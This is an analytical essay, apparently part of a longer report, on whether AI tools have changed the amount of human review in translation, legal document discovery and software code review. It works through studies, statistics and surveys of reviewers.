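The mix of services that clients buy from language companies has changed in a similar way. Lesznyák reports that ordinary human translation fell from 41 per cent of requested services in 2021 to 31 per cent in 2022, before recovering by one point. Other services, such as technical writing and multimedia work, took up the ten points, so clients had not simply switched to post-editing. Post-editing's share grew the following year, from 12 to 16 per cent, but these are shares of a changing total, so we can't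 tell from them whether the number of hours rose.

Much of the growth has probably been in text that translators never see, such as a foreign-language email that someone runs through a translation app. The reader usually can't check the translation against the original, so these translations add no review work.

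## Did software cut the number of documents lawyers read?

Translation agencies have begun to skip human review for some sentences. American litigators have done something similar with documents for over a decade, according to Paul Hastings' *When the AI Is the Reviewer*. Software ranks the documents by likely relevance, and lawyers read the highest-ranked ones first and usually leave most of the rest unopened.

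Suppose a company is being sued and the other side asks for every document about shredding files. The company's lawyers must find those documents and withhold any that are privileged. Federal rules require a lawyer to certify the response after a reasonable inquiry, and require courts to limit searches that cost more than they are worth. The company therefore owes its opponent only a reasonable search, which leaves room for methods that miss some documents.

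In the 1990s, teams of lawyers spent months in warehouses going through paper, as Keeling, Mangum and colleagues (2026) recall in *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*. Email made reading the main cost, because a mailbox that takes minutes to copy can take weeks to read. RAND's 2012 study found that collecting electronic files took about 8 per cent of the cost of producing them, processing took 19 per cent, and review took nearly all the rest.

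Companies first tried to make the reading cheaper by hiring temporary lawyers, or firms in India and the Philippines, but RAND thought American rates for this work had little further to fall. Vendors also sold software that grouped near-identical documents or gathered emails into conversations, and claimed that it let reviewers handle 200 to 500 documents an hour. RAND doubted this, because even at 100 documents an hour a reviewer has only 36 seconds for each, and a speed reader who takes in half the text gets through only about 600 words in that time. Large savings would have to come from reading fewer documents.

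### How technology-assisted review works

Technology-assisted review, also known as predictive coding, works like a spam filter that lawyers train. They read a sample of documents and label each one relevant or irrelevant. The software learns which words and patterns separate the two groups, then scores every other document by how likely it is to be relevant. Lawyers label some of those documents, the software revises its scores, and the process repeats until new labels hardly change the ranking.

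In the older version of technology-assisted review, lawyers finish training the software before they choose a cut-off score. They then read the documents above that score or accept them as relevant, and leave the others. A later version, continuous active learning, has no separate training stage. Lawyers read the highest-ranked documents next, and the software uses each decision to update the ranking. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) describes a form that can start from a single relevant document or a short description of the topic. Review continues until lawyers have read substantially all the relevant documents.

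Ranking documents reduces reading only if lawyers stop before the end of the list. They have to decide when to stop without knowing how many relevant documents are left. They usually take a long run of irrelevant documents as a sign that few relevant ones remain, and then check a random sample of the unread documents.

### Reading 2 per cent of the documents

Two measures of a review's quality are recall, the share of all relevant documents that the review finds, and precision, the share of the documents it selects that are relevant. A company that handed over every document it had would have perfect recall but very low precision.

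*Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) is the best-known comparison of software with human reading. It uses results from a 2009 exercise run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The organisers supplied 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, along with an invented lawsuit and seven requests for documents. The paper analyses two of the eleven teams that took part. H5, a company, wrote large numbers of narrow search queries for one request. A University of Waterloo team handled four requests with a ranking system first built to filter spam.

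For comparison, law students or professional reviewers read a sample of about 7,000 documents for each request, and Grossman and Cormack estimated how the reviewers would have done on the whole collection. Teams could appeal any label, and a senior lawyer made the final decision.

| Request | Team | Share of documents the team read | Recall, team | Recall, reviewers | Precision, team | Precision, reviewers |
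|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | Waterloo | 0.7% | 77.8% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 5.0% |
| 202 | Waterloo | 1.5% | 67.3% | 79.9% | 88.4% | 26.7% |
| 203 | Waterloo | 0.5% | 86.5% | 25.2% | 69.2% | 12.5% |
| 204 | H5 | 2.4% | 76.2% | 36.9% | 84.4% | 25.5% |
| 207 | Waterloo | 4.1% | 76.1% | 79.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
| Average | | 1.9% | 76.7% | 59.3% | 84.7% | 31.7% |

The software teams read 15,521 documents per request on average. Their precision was higher than that of people who read everything, by a margin far too large to be chance, but the average difference in recall was not statistically significant. On three of the five requests, people who read everything would have found about as many relevant documents as the software teams.

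Human review was less reliable than many lawyers had assumed. Grossman and Cormack examined 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had missed on two of the requests, and judged only 4 per cent of them debatable. In one of the missed documents, the sender wrote that he would be shredding until eleven. RAND describes another study in which seven teams of lawyers, with the same training and instructions, sorted 12,000 groups of documents. One team judged 23 per cent of the groups relevant, and another judged 54 per cent relevant.

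The Enron comparison measured what good teams could do, so its results don't show what a typical law firm would achieve. Grossman and Cormack picked the two teams they thought most likely to beat manual review, and Cormack belonged to one of them. On the other hand, relevant documents were more common in the reviewers' sample than in the full collection, which may have made the reviewers look better than they were.

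The fifty-fold saving in reading is also measured against lawyers reading every document, but they often run a keyword search first. If a keyword search had cut the Enron collection to 100,000 documents, reading 15,521 instead would have saved 84 per cent of the reading rather than 98.

### What a sample reveals about the unread documents

Suppose lawyers read the 36,000 highest-ranked documents in a large case, find 18,000 relevant ones and stop, with 1,000,000 documents unread. They then draw 3,000 of the unread documents at random and read those too. Six turn out to be relevant. The calculation, known as an elusion test because it estimates how much has eluded the search, is short:

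share of unread documents that are relevant = 6 ÷ 3,000 = 0.2 per cent

relevant documents missed = 0.2 per cent × 1,000,000 = 2,000

recall = 18,000 ÷ (18,000 + 2,000) = 90 per cent

The lawyers have read 39,000 of 1,036,000 documents, so the average number of reads per document (r) is about 0.04.

The estimate is based on only six documents, so its 95 per cent confidence interval is wide. The search could have missed between about 730 and 4,350 relevant documents, which means recall could be as low as 81 per cent or as high as 96. The test also relies on lawyers recognising relevant documents. If they recognised only six in ten, close to the average for the reviewers in the Enron exercise, the sample would contain ten relevant documents. The search would then have missed about 3,300, and recall would be 84 per cent. Wrongly marking irrelevant documents as relevant would have the opposite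 effect on the estimate.

What if the sample contains no relevant documents at all? If a share p of the unread documents is relevant, the chance that n random ones all turn out irrelevant is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest p that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence, set that chance to 5 per cent and take logarithms:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a sample of 3,000 unread documents contains no relevant ones, the rule puts the share of relevant documents below 0.1 per cent, whether the lawyers left a million documents unread or ten million. Lawyers can therefore check very large volumes by reading a small sample.

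But lawyers care about recall, which does depend on the volume. A rate of 0.1 per cent means up to 1,000 missed documents in a million unread ones and up to 10,000 in ten million. If the lawyers had found 18,000 relevant documents in each case, the same clean sample would establish a minimum recall of 95 per cent in the smaller case and only 64 per cent in the larger. To get the same assurance for ten million unread documents, they would have to sample 30,000.

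### Instructions instead of examples

With generative AI, lawyers write instructions instead of labelling examples to train the software, though they still have to test those instructions. Law firms already write protocols that tell human reviewers what counts as relevant. *Beyond the Bar*, a study from the software company Relativity and the firm Redgrave Data, tested whether GPT-4 could work from such a protocol in a live legal matter.

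Keeling and colleagues tested Relativity's tool aiR for Review on 1,600 documents from a client's earlier legal matter. They compared its decisions with those of human reviewers and found recall of 89 per cent and precision of 85 per cent. Results varied by type of document. The tool was less consistent at issue coding, tagging each document with the topics in dispute, and its accuracy often depended on the nuances of the topic.

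The client and an e-discovery vendor helped choose the documents. In *Results Are In*, a post for Relativity's own blog, Keeling also described a second test of the tool, on about 45,000 documents. The figures come from people close to the market for the product, though that doesn't make the figures wrong.

A comparison with human coding also can't show that the tool is better than people, because every disagreement counts as the tool's error, even when the human was wrong. Given how often reviewers made mistakes in the Enron exercise, some of the missing 11 per cent may be human error.

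The tool's precision of 85 per cent may not carry over to a large case, because precision depends on how common relevant documents are. If a quarter of the 1,600 documents were relevant, the tool would have found 356 of the 400 relevant ones and wrongly flagged about 63 of the other 1,200, or 5.2 per cent. At the same error rates, in a case with a million documents of which 20,000 were relevant, it would flag 17,800 correctly and about 51,000 wrongly. Its precision would fall to 26 per cent, and lawyers who checked every flagged document would have about 69,000 to read.

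### Cheaper machine reading

The AI part of document review is getting cheaper. In October 2025 Relativity decided to include unlimited AI-assisted review in its offer, and within weeks its rival Everlaw announced it would bundle most AI features into its basic price. In its forecast for 2026, the law firm Finnegan describes a price war and compares it to the 2019 race among stockbrokers to stop charging commission.

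A small survey taken between August and November 2026 suggests that AI review now costs clearly less than human review. *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* (Robinson, 2026) reports 47 responses, of which 23 gave a per-document price for both AI review and review by lawyers on site. The AI price was in an entirely lower band in 18 of those 23 responses, and it was clearly higher in none. Robinson is chief marketing officer of HaystackID, which sells both kinds of review. The prices are self-reported, not taken from invoices, and human quality checks can add to the cost of AI review.

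Several respondents gave price ranges that began or ended at 50 cents a document. At 50 documents an hour, that price would bring in 25 dollars an hour to cover the lawyer, the supervisor and the vendor's profit, so human review has little room to compete on price.

Cheap machine reading could also send more documents to lawyers. Companies have used keywords to limit how many documents they review, partly because each one cost money to review. If a machine can read them all for almost nothing, the other side can argue that it should, and the machine will flag some of the extra documents for a person to read.

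In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, the plaintiffs objected to LinkedIn's plan to filter its documents by keyword before giving them to aiR. A federal court in California rejected the objection on 30 June 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026). The plaintiffs had not challenged the keywords themselves, and courts had already allowed keyword filtering ahead of older kinds of technology-assisted review.

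### How much proof courts and agencies want

The LinkedIn plaintiffs also asked for error rates, elusion estimates and the protocol for human checks. The court refused because the plaintiffs had not pointed to any specific gap in what LinkedIn produced. WilmerHale advises parties who want such figures to require them in their agreement before discovery starts. According to Paul Hastings, the ruling did not settle questions about testing and prompts.

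Government investigators tend to ask for more. Robey-Phillips and Solinger (2026) write in *Generative AI Does Not Eliminate Discovery Burden* that prosecutors often demand details of review protocols and question companies closely about their AI methods. In November 2026, the trade news site ComplexDiscovery pointed readers to reported thresholds for AI-assisted review at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which examines mergers.

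Testing adds little to the hours of review. At 50 documents an hour, a sample of 3,000 takes 60 hours, while reading the million unread documents would take 20,000 hours. Even a sample ten times as large would add 600 hours.

A demand for higher recall can add much more reading. In the elusion example, only one unread document in 500 is relevant. To raise recall from 90 to 95 per cent, lawyers would need to find another 1,000 relevant documents among the unread ones, although the ranking would put the documents most likely to be relevant first. If the FTC's thresholds turn out to include a minimum for recall, their effect on reading hours will depend mostly on how high that minimum is.

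### What lawyers still read

Lawyers have been slowest to hand privilege review over to software. Technology-assisted review has worked less well for privilege than for relevance, so many practitioners still have people read document by document, according to Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026). To judge privilege, the software has to work out who was advising whom and why, which an email's topic may not reveal. For example, an email to a lawyer about lunch is not privileged, but an email between two managers may be if it passes on a lawyer's advice.

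Low precision can do harm as well as waste time. A company that hands over a privileged email has shown its opponent its own legal advice, and Grossman and Cormack cite a 2010 case in which a party lost its claim to privilege partly because it had produced over 30 per cent too many documents.

In the elusion example, a second reading of all 18,000 relevant documents for privilege would raise the total from 39,000 readings to 57,000. If AI then took over the whole search for relevant documents, lawyers would still have to do 21,000 readings for privilege and the sample. They could reduce this number by having a person check only the riskier documents for privilege, such as those that mention a lawyer.

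Tools for privilege review are becoming available, but there is little public evidence of how well they work. Arnold & Porter describes using Relativity's aiR for Privilege in a large antitrust case. On 30 November 2026, Amazon Web Services announced legal features meant to help with privilege decisions while leaving the final decision to lawyers. Robinson (2026) reported in *AWS Quick legal launch pitches privilege assessment without accuracy figures* that Amazon gave no accuracy or error rates.

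The documents that lawyers still read may also take longer each, so, as with mammograms, the share of documents removed can be a poor guide to the share of hours saved. Lighthouse's *Using AI, a Tech Company Reduced Review by 80%*, a vendor's account of an FTC investigation, reports that the set of documents shrank from 750,000 to 158,000. Reviewers had been getting through 10 documents an hour, and reached as many as 60 when they could tag issues in bulk. At the slower speed, 158,000 documents would take 15,800 hours, more than the 15,000 hours that all 750,000 would take at 50 an hour. At the faster speed, the 158,000 would take about 2,600 hours.

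### Has total reading fallen?

The software has almost certainly reduced reading per case where lawyers use it on documents they would otherwise have read themselves. Total reading across all cases also depends on how many documents companies collect. RAND cites a software vendor's study in which predictive coding would have saved about 80 per cent of lawyers' hours on a set that people had already reviewed. At that rate, the number of documents would have to grow fivefold for lawyers to spend as many hours as before.

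Growth of 12 per cent a year from 2012 to 2026 would be enough for a fivefold increase. Companies may well have increased their stored data that fast, and would have done so even if review had stayed expensive, so such growth need not be rebound. However, only the documents they collect for a case add to review work. Lawyers limit collection to certain employees and dates, and software removes exact duplicates, so the volume for review may have grown much more slowly than storage.

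Keeling said at an event described in Vanderbilt Law School's *GenAI and Its Implications on the Legal Field* that projects can involve tens of millions of documents. At 50 documents an hour, ten million would take 200,000 hours to read. No company would have paid for that. The parties would have agreed on a narrower search instead, so some of the reading that software appears to save would never have happened.

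The number of cases also changes. American companies reported 2,555 planned mergers to the government in fiscal 2026, 27.4 per cent more than the year before (Robinson, 2026, *September HSR reported transactions slip to 193*). Only some of these filings lead to a large demand for documents, so they are a rough guide to the amount of review.

Spending is also hard to interpret. RAND's figures can't show a trend, and they come from a time when none of the eight companies it studied used predictive coding for review. Even if spending on human review had fallen since then, the cause could be lower pay, a move to cheaper firms, or fewer hours.

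The growth in paralegal jobs that Bessen noted is weak evidence that people read more documents, because contract lawyers do much of the reading in large cases. Job growth before 2012 is also weak evidence about the effect of software that replaces reading, because at the end of 2011 RAND could not find any publicised case in which someone had used predictive coding.

In *Can Robots Be Lawyers?*, Remus and Levy (2017) found from law firms' billing records that document review took up only about 4 per cent of lawyers' hours at the largest American firms. Some of the work had probably disappeared, but firms had also passed a lot of it to outside vendors and temporary staff, whose hours would not count as the firm's own. People outside the large firms may therefore still have been reading many documents.

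The most important labour data are missing. Official American statistics have no separate category for document reviewers and count contract lawyers together with all other lawyers, so they can't show how many people do this work, for how many hours or at what pay. RAND judged that rates were close to the bottom, but that was in 2012, before generative AI arrived. Total reading hours have probably fallen, because the savings per case are so large, but nobody can measure the drop without timesheets from the staffing agencies and vendors that employ the readers.

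## Does AI-written code bring more code review?

Software companies log code reviews, so we can count how many changes people reviewed once AI was writing most of the code. Nobody keeps a similar count of the documents that lawyers read.

The most detailed record comes from He and colleagues, who analysed 196,212 pull requests that 802 developers at a software firm made from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. The firm paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools.

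### How much of the doubling came from AI

At the firm He and colleagues studied, the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in the first four months of 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Other things had also changed at the firm, so the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among developers whose AI use stayed the same.

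Suppose a developer goes from 20 changes a month to 30 after starting to use AI, while colleagues who haven't started using it go from 20 to 22. The developer's output grew by a factor of 1.5 and the colleagues' by 1.1, so the increase attributed to AI is a factor of about 1.36 (1.5 divided by 1.1).

At the real firm, starting to use AI raised a developer's output by about 12 per cent, and output rose further as they used it more. At the level of use in April 2026, the two effects together multiplied output by 1.46. The rest of the doubling in output came for all developers at about the same time in early 2026, so this method can't identify its cause. AI may have caused that part too, because better models or AI reviewers could have helped everyone in the same month. He and colleagues therefore estimate that AI multiplied output by between about 1.5 and 2.09.

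Even the minimum of 1.5 may be too high, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily, and productive people may use them more. Two stricter methods, which compared new users only with people who had not yet started, gave average effects of adoption of 14 and 18 per cent, and neither estimate was clearly different from zero. But by 2026 few such people were left to compare with.

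Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, which would have given reviewers more items but no more code. The share of changes with ten lines or fewer fell from 31 to 22 per cent. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

### More reviews and lower coverage

The firm also had more developers by April 2026, so the total number of changes grew 3.1-fold. The number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, and AI reviewers filled much of the gap. Human coverage fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share of changes with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent.

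The table applies these shares to every 100 changes in early 2025, which had become 310 by April 2026.

| Changes | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 | 2.4 times |
| Reviewed with a human comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| Approved silently | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 | 9 times |

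People therefore also commented on more changes than before, even though the share of changes with comments had fallen. The number of changes that no person reviewed grew fastest, partly because late in the period the firm began letting AI approve some changes.

These calculations assume that the volume and the shares start from the same period. The volume figure starts from January to April 2025, but He and colleagues give no starting month for the 89 and 39 per cent. A different starting share would hardly affect the conclusion about coverage, since reviewed changes would have more than doubled even if people had reviewed every change at the start. It would affect the result for comments more. He and colleagues report elsewhere that the share of merged changes with a human comment peaked at about 48 per cent before the target. From that starting share, commented changes would have grown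 by a factor of 1.4 instead of 1.7.

### Did reviewers spend more hours?

The firm's logs don't include reading time (t), and coverage doesn't fully capture reads per item (r) because several people may review one change.

If silent approvals took no time and commented reviews took as long as before, total review hours would have risen 1.7 times. If both kinds took equally long, hours would have risen 2.4 times. So the shift towards silent approval can't cancel the growth in volume by itself. To keep total hours flat, reviewers would also have had to spend at least 40 per cent less time on each review, or about a quarter less if commented reviews started at 48 per cent.

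That would have been hard to do carefully, because the changes were longer. Lines changed per developer rose 2.4-fold, and with more developers, the firm's total rose about 3.5-fold. If the changes people reviewed were of average length, the amount of code they reviewed rose about 2.7-fold. But AI may write wordier code, in which case line counts overstate how much there was to understand.

The increase looks smaller after allowing for the firm's growth. Reviewed changes per developer rose by a factor of about 1.6, and those that received comments by only about 1.1. If AI raised output by a factor of 1.46 and also caused the whole fall in coverage, it increased reviewed changes per developer by about 12 per cent. Using the higher output estimate of 2.09, the increase was about 60 per cent. So AI probably increased the amount of human review at this firm, but by much less than the amount of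 code grew.

The doubled load per reviewer reported by He and colleagues is the growth in all changes divided by the growth in reviewers. The load grew by a factor of about 1.6 if only the changes that a person reviewed are counted. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved about twice as many as before without commenting.

### Longer waits

The firm labels changes that it attributes to AI. He and his colleagues compared labelled and unlabelled changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for the size of the change. After the target was announced, AI-labelled changes took about 20 per cent longer to go from the first human review to being merged or closed. They received about 9 per cent more human comments but did not go through more rounds of revision.

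The extra 20 per cent includes time when nobody was looking at the change, so it could be due to busy reviewers as much as difficult code. Other evidence on revision is less favourable to AI. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code.

Across the whole firm, waits grew during 2025. At the worst point, the slowest tenth of all merged changes took 66 hours or more. That figure fell in early 2026 because more changes merged without a human comment. Among changes with a human comment, the same measure rose from about 63 hours to 114 and was still around 73 in 2026.

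### What reverts can say about quality

The share of changes that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, declined slightly. If the fall in human review had let many more serious faults through, reverts would likely have become more common.

This is good evidence that quality didn't suddenly collapse, but weak evidence that it held up. Reverts per developer still rose by a factor of about 1.4, while all changes per developer rose by a factor of 1.8. Customers notice the number of failures more than the failure rate. The measure also doesn't link a revert to the change it undid, so it can't show whether faults were more common in unreviewed changes.

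Counting reverts also misses many kinds of fault. A programmer who finds a mistake may patch it instead of undoing the whole change, and AI makes patches easier to write. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, more than new features, which rose 2.1-fold. He et al. had no data from the firm's bug tracker, so they couldn't tell whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They did check whether programmers soon had to repair their own AI-labelled changes. Fixes were more common within a week of such a change, but new features were too, by almost the same amount, which suggests that the programmers were simply busier.

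None of these figures would show whether code that works today will be hard to modify next year. They also wouldn't show that people had come to trust the AI reviewer too much until it let through a fault that somebody noticed.

### Why one firm may be an upper bound

He and colleagues think the gain in output at this firm is closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. The firm was keen on AI, had no spending limit and had set a public target. By April 2026 it was spending an average of 856 dollars a month per developer on one of its tools, up from 42 dollars the previous July. Much of its code was also new. Adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in collections of code created since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. A bank with thirty-year-old software might gain much less.

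Even if this firm's output growth is an upper bound, other firms could need more human review. This firm was equally keen on AI reviewers, and the share of its changes reviewed by people fell by about a quarter. If a more cautious firm's output rose 2.5 times and people still reviewed 89 per cent of its changes, it would need more human reviews than this firm did. The study also ends in April 2026, when developers were using AI more heavily than ever, so newer tools could push output past this bound.

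### Public AI projects

Public projects are a useful comparison because most of them had no such target. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) measured code review in 2,135 public repositories (shared stores of a project's code) run by organisations that develop AI. They compared early 2024, before AI agents wrote much code, with the nine months to June 2026. By the end, 17 per cent of pull requests carried traces of AI use, a minimum because many tools leave none.

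Humans consistently reviewed roughly 80 per cent of changes without AI markers. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-marked changes. That gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues weighted each repository by its number of regular contributors instead of its number of changes, so it may come from a few projects in which few people produce a lot of code.

The largest fall in human review was among 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter. Bodkin and colleagues call them "fleet operators" because they use automation to submit changes in bulk. People reviewed 49 per cent of their merged changes in early 2024 and 22 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Bodkin and colleagues see a general trend towards less human review as signs of automation increase, but they defined these accounts by volume alone and did not check whether the accounts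 used AI.

Their monthly counts can also be used to calculate how many changes people reviewed in total. The table compares the first quarter of 2024 with the second quarter of 2026, for all the repositories and for the 332 active in every quarter studied.

| | All repositories | Same 332 repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in merged changes | 2.9 times | 1.5 times |
| Share reviewed by a person, 2024 | 76% | 76% |
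| Share reviewed by a person, 2026 | 69% | 78% |
| Growth in changes reviewed by a person | 2.6 times | 1.5 times |

In the 332 established repositories, human review kept up with the extra code. The fall in coverage across the full set came mostly from a small group of high-volume accounts, whose share of merged changes rose from 5 to 15 per cent. Without them, coverage would have stayed at 77 per cent. Much of the growth in the full set also came from new projects, as the number of active repositories rose from 465 to 1,152, so the 332 established repositories better show what happened to existing reviewers.

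Human comments per thousand lines of code fell by more than half, which Bodkin and colleagues take as a sign that reviewers paid less attention. Most of the fall, though, comes from longer changes. The average reviewed change grew by 74 per cent, from about 360 lines to 630, while the number of comments on it fell by 22 per cent, from 1.4 to 1.1. This suggests either that reviewers read less closely or that the extra lines were routine.

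*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a second study of public projects, reports that people reviewed a smaller share of changes by AI agents than of changes by other people, but that the gap was narrowing. Projects also seemed to skip review more often for safer changes. In projects that merged some changes without review, 69 per cent of agents' changes to tests went in unreviewed, compared with 25 per cent of their bug fixes. For human authors, the share was between 8 and 14 per cent for every type of change.

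### Who does the extra reviewing

Total hours also don't show who has to work them. A beginner can write code with AI, but an experienced project member usually needs to approve it.

*AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) looked for this shift in open-source projects owned by Microsoft. The preview of GitHub Copilot, an early tool that suggested code as a programmer typed, launched in June 2021 and supported five programming languages, so the study compared projects in those languages with projects in others, before and after the launch.

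Pull requests rose by about 4 per cent in the supported languages, and authors had to revise each one slightly more. Less active contributors wrote more code, while the most active quarter reviewed 6.5 per cent more pull requests and made 19 per cent fewer commits (saved batches of edits).

The increase in reviewing was small, about ten pull requests a year for an experienced contributor who had already reviewed about 166. Xu and colleagues estimate that the same contributor made 164 fewer commits a year. Ten reviews would have to take as long as 164 commits to explain that loss, so something else probably contributed. Xu and colleagues also couldn't see which individuals used Copilot, and the difference between the increase in reviewing among experienced contributors and among others was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

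These data are from 2020 to 2022, and today's agents produce far more code than Copilot's suggestions did, so the extra reviewing could now be much greater. But AI may no longer reduce how much code experienced people write. At the firm with the doubling target, adopting AI raised the output of senior engineers by 42 per cent and of more junior ones by 27 per cent, though the difference could be due to chance.

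### Much more code, few more releases

If reviewers are the bottleneck, a surge in code should lead to a much smaller rise in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tested this on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier.

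Developers made 180 per cent more commits and opened 2.5 times as many pull requests after adopting every generation of AI coding tool up to autonomous agents. But they worked on only 50 per cent more projects and published only 30 per cent more releases, the packaged versions that users install.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as review. The key number is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more code can make up for a lack of human effort. It is a different quantity from the elasticity of demand, ε. When σ is below 1 and human effort stays fixed, even an unlimited supply of code can raise the next stage's output by no more than a factor of

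(1 − θ)^(σ ÷ (σ − 1))

Here θ is the percentage by which the stage's output initially rises when it receives one per cent more code. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes the exponent −1/3. Unlimited code would then raise output at the next stage by at most 26 per cent if θ is 0.5, and could slightly more than double it if θ is 0.9.

The model fits the data, but Demirer and colleagues did not measure review, so they can't show that review is the human effort in short supply. Testing, deciding what to build or a lack of users could also hold back releases. Reviewers do report strain. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes heavier review loads and shallower reviews at a large multinational.

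The 180 per cent figure also overstates the increase in code reaching reviewers. It averages each developer's percentage change, so somebody who goes from one commit a week to three counts as much as somebody who goes from 100 to 300. Among the most active quarter of developers, who write most of the code, the three generations of tools together added about 90 per cent.

Review may have risen by more than the 30 per cent rise in releases, because reviewers also work on pull requests that never reach a user. If people had reviewed the same share of pull requests as before, the average developer's work would have received 2.5 times as many reviews.

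Some of that reviewing would have had little value. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces, where the number of new apps had generally risen since mid-2025. Total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps had almost no users. Many makers of such apps would have little reason to pay for a careful human review.

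## How do code reviewers cope, and do AI reviewers relieve them?

Company logs show how many changes people review, but not how carefully they read them or how tiring the work is. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, then surveyed a random sample of people who had recently commented on code there. All four researchers did the work at Microsoft, though they don't name the company they studied.

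About 9 per cent of the 28,130 people emailed replied between 29 July and 21 August 2026, giving 2,590 usable responses. Different people got different questions, so most questions about what had changed since AI began writing code drew only 240 to 320 answers. People fed up with review may have been more likely to reply. Most of the interviewees had unusually heavy review loads, so their accounts are probably gloomier than average.

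### What has become harder

The table gives the share of respondents who saw each change and the share who saw the opposite. The rest noticed no difference.

| Since AI began writing code | More, or agree | Less, or disagree |
|---|---|---|
| My reviews focus more on design and intent | 71% | 14% |
| Changes are too large | 60% | 13% |
| Keeping up with reviews is difficult | 56% | 22% |
| Review is mentally draining | 56% | 24% |
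| Authors can't explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| My reviews are less thorough than I wanted | 47% | 19% |
| Code is subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| Changes lack evidence of testing | 34% | 34% |
| Code breaks the project's conventions | 33% | 34% |
| Descriptions leave out needed context | 20% | 47% |

Some interviewees said AI now clears up small errors, which frees them to ask whether a change is a good idea. But reviewers also focus on design because there is too much code to read line by line. And 44 per cent said authors discuss design with them less in advance, while 20 per cent disagreed. Some of the design work that used to happen before anyone wrote code now happens during review.

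The median respondent to the survey spent roughly 6 to 10 hours a week reviewing. This figure isn't comparable with the older estimate of 3.2 hours per developer at Google, because the survey invited only people who had recently reviewed something. There is better evidence that review time has increased in the answers to a question about how people had adapted, where 34 per cent said they were giving more time to review.

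### Why a heavy load leads to shallow reading

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* presents a theory of these changes based on what programmers write in public. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues used a language model to extract claims from 3,100 articles and Reddit threads, then assembled the claims by hand into 26 factors and 67 links between them.

When agents produce more code, a team can spend more hours on review or give each change less attention. More hours of review leave less time for programming, which many developers prefer, so they lose motivation and read less carefully anyway. Skimming also makes later reviews harder, because reviewers who skim changes understand less of the program.

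AI-written code also tends to look tidy and conventional, which reviewers have learned to associate with competent programmers, so they review it less carefully. Suspicious reviewers catch more mistakes but take longer.

Agarwal and colleagues present this as a theory for others to test. Their sources include companies that sell review tools, and some of their source texts may be AI-written. The survey by Newman and colleagues is consistent with this theory, since more people reported both heavier loads and less thorough reviews, but it doesn't show that one caused the other.

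The theory leaves open whether fully automated review makes code better or worse. Some of its sources report that AI reviewers catch real defects, while others report that AI reviewers miss the serious ones and raise false alarms.

### Faster reviews, but no easier to keep up

Of the 2,590 respondents, 82 per cent had used AI themselves to review code, and most of those used it at least half the time. Among people asked about its effects, 78 per cent said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 4 per cent said it had reduced it. Reviewing had become faster according to 68 per cent and slower according to 11 per cent.

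Newman and colleagues found no evidence that AI made it easier to keep up. None of their four measures of AI use and exposure was associated with less difficulty, and people who had used AI for review found it slightly harder to keep up than those who hadn't.

This doesn't prove that AI fails to help, because people with too much to review have the most reason to use it. One interviewee built a review agent after realising that reviews could fill eight hours a day. Suppose one developer has 10 changes a week to review and spends five hours on them without AI. Another has 30 changes, which would take 15 hours, and uses AI to finish them in 10 hours. AI saves the second developer five hours a week, but in a survey the second developer would still look worse off than the first.

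The survey's design also makes any benefit hard to detect. The questions about speed and quality went to different people from the questions about keeping up, so nobody can check whether those who felt faster were coping better. Almost everyone at the company (93 per cent) had also seen a bot comment on changes they were reviewing. The survey therefore mostly compares people who had more AI help with people who had less, and can't show what would happen if the company switched the AI off.

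Routine AI review hadn't been enough at this company. More than half of the respondents found it harder to keep up, and a third were spending more time on review. This is some evidence against the prediction that automation will shrink human review in software, although the survey relies on self-reports and didn't measure how many people were spending less time on review.

### Sorting through AI comments

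People also have to check an AI reviewer's comments. Among respondents asked about these comments, 89 per cent said they checked whether the comments were valid or relevant. More than half said that, at least half the time, the comments were too long or complicated, or missed important issues, and 28 per cent said that checking them was difficult or slow at least half the time.

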